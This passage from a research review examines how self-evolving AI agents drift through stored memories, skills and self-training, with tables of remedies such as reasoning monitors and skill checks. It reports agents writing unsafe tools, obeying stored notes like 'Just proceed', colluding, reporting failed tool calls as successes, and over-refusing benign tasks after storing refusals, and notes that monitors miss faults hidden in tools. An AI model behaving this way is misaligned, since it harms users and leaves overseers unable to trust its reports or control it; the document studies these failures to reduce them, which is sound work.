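Saved tools and skills led to the most failures, at 56%, compared with 39% for changed instructions and 37% for changed memory procedures. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

### Do agents use what they store?

A stored lesson can cause drift only if the agent acts on it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' stored experience to see whether their behaviour would change, using 13 models and nine environments. Replacing full records with irrelevant ones greatly reduced success on most tasks. Changing distilled summaries usually had little effect. In a web-browsing system that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success, but replacing their words with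 meaningless symbols made hardly any difference.

This complicates the experiments with benign tasks, because the comparison with padding used the same memory system, ReasoningBank. That comparison put the padding in the system instructions and removed the memory section. It therefore rules out length as the cause, but a memory section full of meaningless text might also have made the agents less safe. Repeating the safety tests with scrambled summaries would show whether it does.

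In *The Memory Trap*, by contrast, short notes often had much stronger effects than full transcripts. A likely reason is that a note such as "Just proceed" is an instruction, whereas many of the summaries that agents ignored were too vague to act on. So although agents ignore some of the lessons they distill, this offers little protection against lessons phrased as orders.

Stored experience doesn't always carry harm forward. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21, but the harm carried over into a new session in only 15. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) varied how much benign history the agent had accumulated while keeping the test situations fixed, and found that the pattern of risk depended substantially on how the memory was built.

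### Reducing the drift

Several remedies have measured effects, though the rows below come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules (Shao and colleagues) | Successful requests for harmful code | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| The same instruction, in the cases with past ratings | Unsafe actions | 71.8% | 51.4% |
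| Checking skills when the agent saves and retrieves them (Mao and colleagues) | Harm in a new session | 21.3% | 4.0% |
| Monitoring the agent's written reasoning (Das and colleagues) | Harmful outputs that got through | 79 of 79 | 23 of 79 |

Checking skills twice gave the largest reduction and kept performance on benign tasks during learning within 0.4 points. It also acts on the stored material before an agent relies on it.

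The monitor mistakenly flagged 11 of 113 harmless outputs. About two-fifths of the outputs in the test were harmful. If only 1% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one in fifteen flagged outputs would be harmful. The monitor also caught only 54.8% of failures involving saved tools and skills, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

Storing refusals also helps. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful behaviour rose much less when GPT-4o's memory included refusals of harmful tasks, but the agent completed fewer benign tasks because it refused too many of them. It seems to have overgeneralised from its refusals, as other agents did from their permissions.

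### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some agents learn by further training, which changes their parameters. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on coding problems they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the coding training.

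A simpler form of self-training uses agreement as the reward, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. The model answers the same question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it earns a reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with the agreement reward and compared this with training on the true answers. The two methods did about equally well at first, but later the agreement reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Better settings delayed the collapse to around 1,000 training steps but didn't prevent it.

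In theory, rewarding a model for giving its most common answer makes that answer more common. Let p be the probability of that answer. If each round of training fully maximised the reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the previous version of the model, each round would multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer was correct. With β = 1, a probability of 60% would become 80% after one round and 92% after two. Real training moves p only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

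*Co-RL* (2026) proves a similar result for a question with one right and one wrong answer. Training further raises the probability of whichever answer the model is already more likely to give, even if that answer is wrong. A probability of exactly one half is an unstable equilibrium.

He and colleagues trained the model on 25 individual problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right on only three of them. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

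Training on wrong answers can still help a model. When He and colleagues trained one on 32 problems, it improved on other maths tests even though almost all the majority answers were wrong. Training sets of up to 128 problems didn't cause a collapse, but sets of 512 or more did.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, in batches of 256, changing only the source of the reward. In the first batch, 76 of the problems used in the analysis had wrong majority answers, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. They attribute this to the model updating its parameters using the whole batch. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

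Errors cancel in this way if they are specific to individual problems. To test what happens when they aren't, the researchers altered correct labels and compared the resulting update with the one from true answers. They scored the comparison so that 1 means the two updates point in the same direction and a negative number means they point away from each other.

| Altered labels | Chosen at random | Chosen by response length |
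|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to measurement error. Agreement is a sign of correctness when a model's mistakes are scattered, but it reinforces an error that recurs across many problems, such as a common misconception. In the batches Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors of majority voting were about as scattered as random noise.

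Training with the true answers still worked better than training with the agreement reward. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on a held-out maths test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the agreement reward and to 84.5% with the true answers. Twenty steps is too few to test for the collapse that He and colleagues saw in longer runs, but small errors in the same direction had already begun to accumulate. The two studies are fairly consistent, because training on one problem at a time leaves no other problems to correct a wrong label.

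Rewarding the majority answer is riskier on harder problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. According to *TRUER* (2026), 82% of the remaining reward errors late in one training run were rewards for wrong answers. The proportion of correct rewards can be high even when the majority answer is wrong, because the many wrong answers outside the majority correctly earn nothing.

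The feedback resembles preference counting on the lake, where every fall made the next one more likely. But a maths problem has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model, and the model's early votes are evidence about that answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and answers nine times, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. The agent's first fall on the lake, by contrast, contained no information about what the designer wanted.

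The long-run behaviour also differs. An urn can settle at any share of red balls, whereas majority voting rewards only the leading answer and so pushes the model towards certainty. In a large batch, other problems can outweigh a wrong label, but nothing the agent learned elsewhere on the lake reduced its count for holes. The model most like the hole-seeking agent is one that trains repeatedly on a single question it usually gets wrong.

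### What has changed in the agent?

All this drift widens the intent gap, but different changes inside an agent could produce it. The customer-service agent that began granting unreasonable refunds may have come to value refunds, or it may have wanted good ratings all along and learned that refunds earn them. It may also have just continued the pattern of the examples in its context, as language models learn to do in training. An observer who applied inverse reinforcement learning to its refunds would need to know what the agent believed before inferring what it wanted.

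Shao and colleagues' models took no unsafe actions without their histories. This shows that the memories matter, but it doesn't show why, because we would expect the same result under all three explanations. It also doesn't show that the agent's objective never changed, because resetting the hole-seeker's counts would also erase its preference for holes.

A better test would keep the stored actions and reverse their ratings. An agent that acts on its beliefs about reward should then avoid the actions it used to repeat, while one that only imitates should keep repeating them. The collusion game comes close to this test, since agents colluded less after seeing collusion fail. However, an attempt could fail because many of the other agents declined to collude, so imitating them would sometimes reduce collusion too.

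| Study | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Behaviour with and without memory | A belief about ratings or imitation |
| Han and colleagues, maths test | Drift from successful reward-seeking | A false belief that code isn't worth its cost, or imitation |
| Zhao and colleagues, benign tasks | Memory from prompt length, and some added ability from willingness | Whether the content of the memories mattered |
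| Liang and colleagues | Overbroad notes from overbroad reading | A new goal or a false belief about the user |
| Das and colleagues | Learning agents from paired agents that save nothing | Which saved change caused a failure |

Several of the results fit a change in the agents' beliefs better than a change in their goals. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking it. After the tool changed without warning, they reported failures as successes, and when its documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience. The agents seem to have trusted the tool too much, and nothing suggests that they had stopped wanting correct results. Similarly, an agent with a note that the user never wants to confirm anything may still be trying to do what the user wants, but be wrong about what that is.

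The notes about speed are harder to classify. An agent that follows such a note may falsely believe that the user still wants speed, or it may have acquired a new objective and would put speed first even if the user objected. Telling the agent that the earlier request applied only to one task would help distinguish these cases.

A changed belief is again the simplest explanation for the self-trained models' maths results, because the reward for agreement stayed the same throughout while the models' confidence in particular answers changed. It is less clear why models stopped refusing some harmful requests after self-training. They may have become worse at recognising such requests or less inclined to refuse them, and the refusal rate doesn't show which.

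Telling agents to decide for themselves prevented less than a third of the unsafe actions in Shao and colleagues' cases, so treating old lessons as binding was probably only part of the cause of drift. The rest may come from imitation that an instruction can't stop, or from the agents' inference that people now want whatever earned good ratings before.
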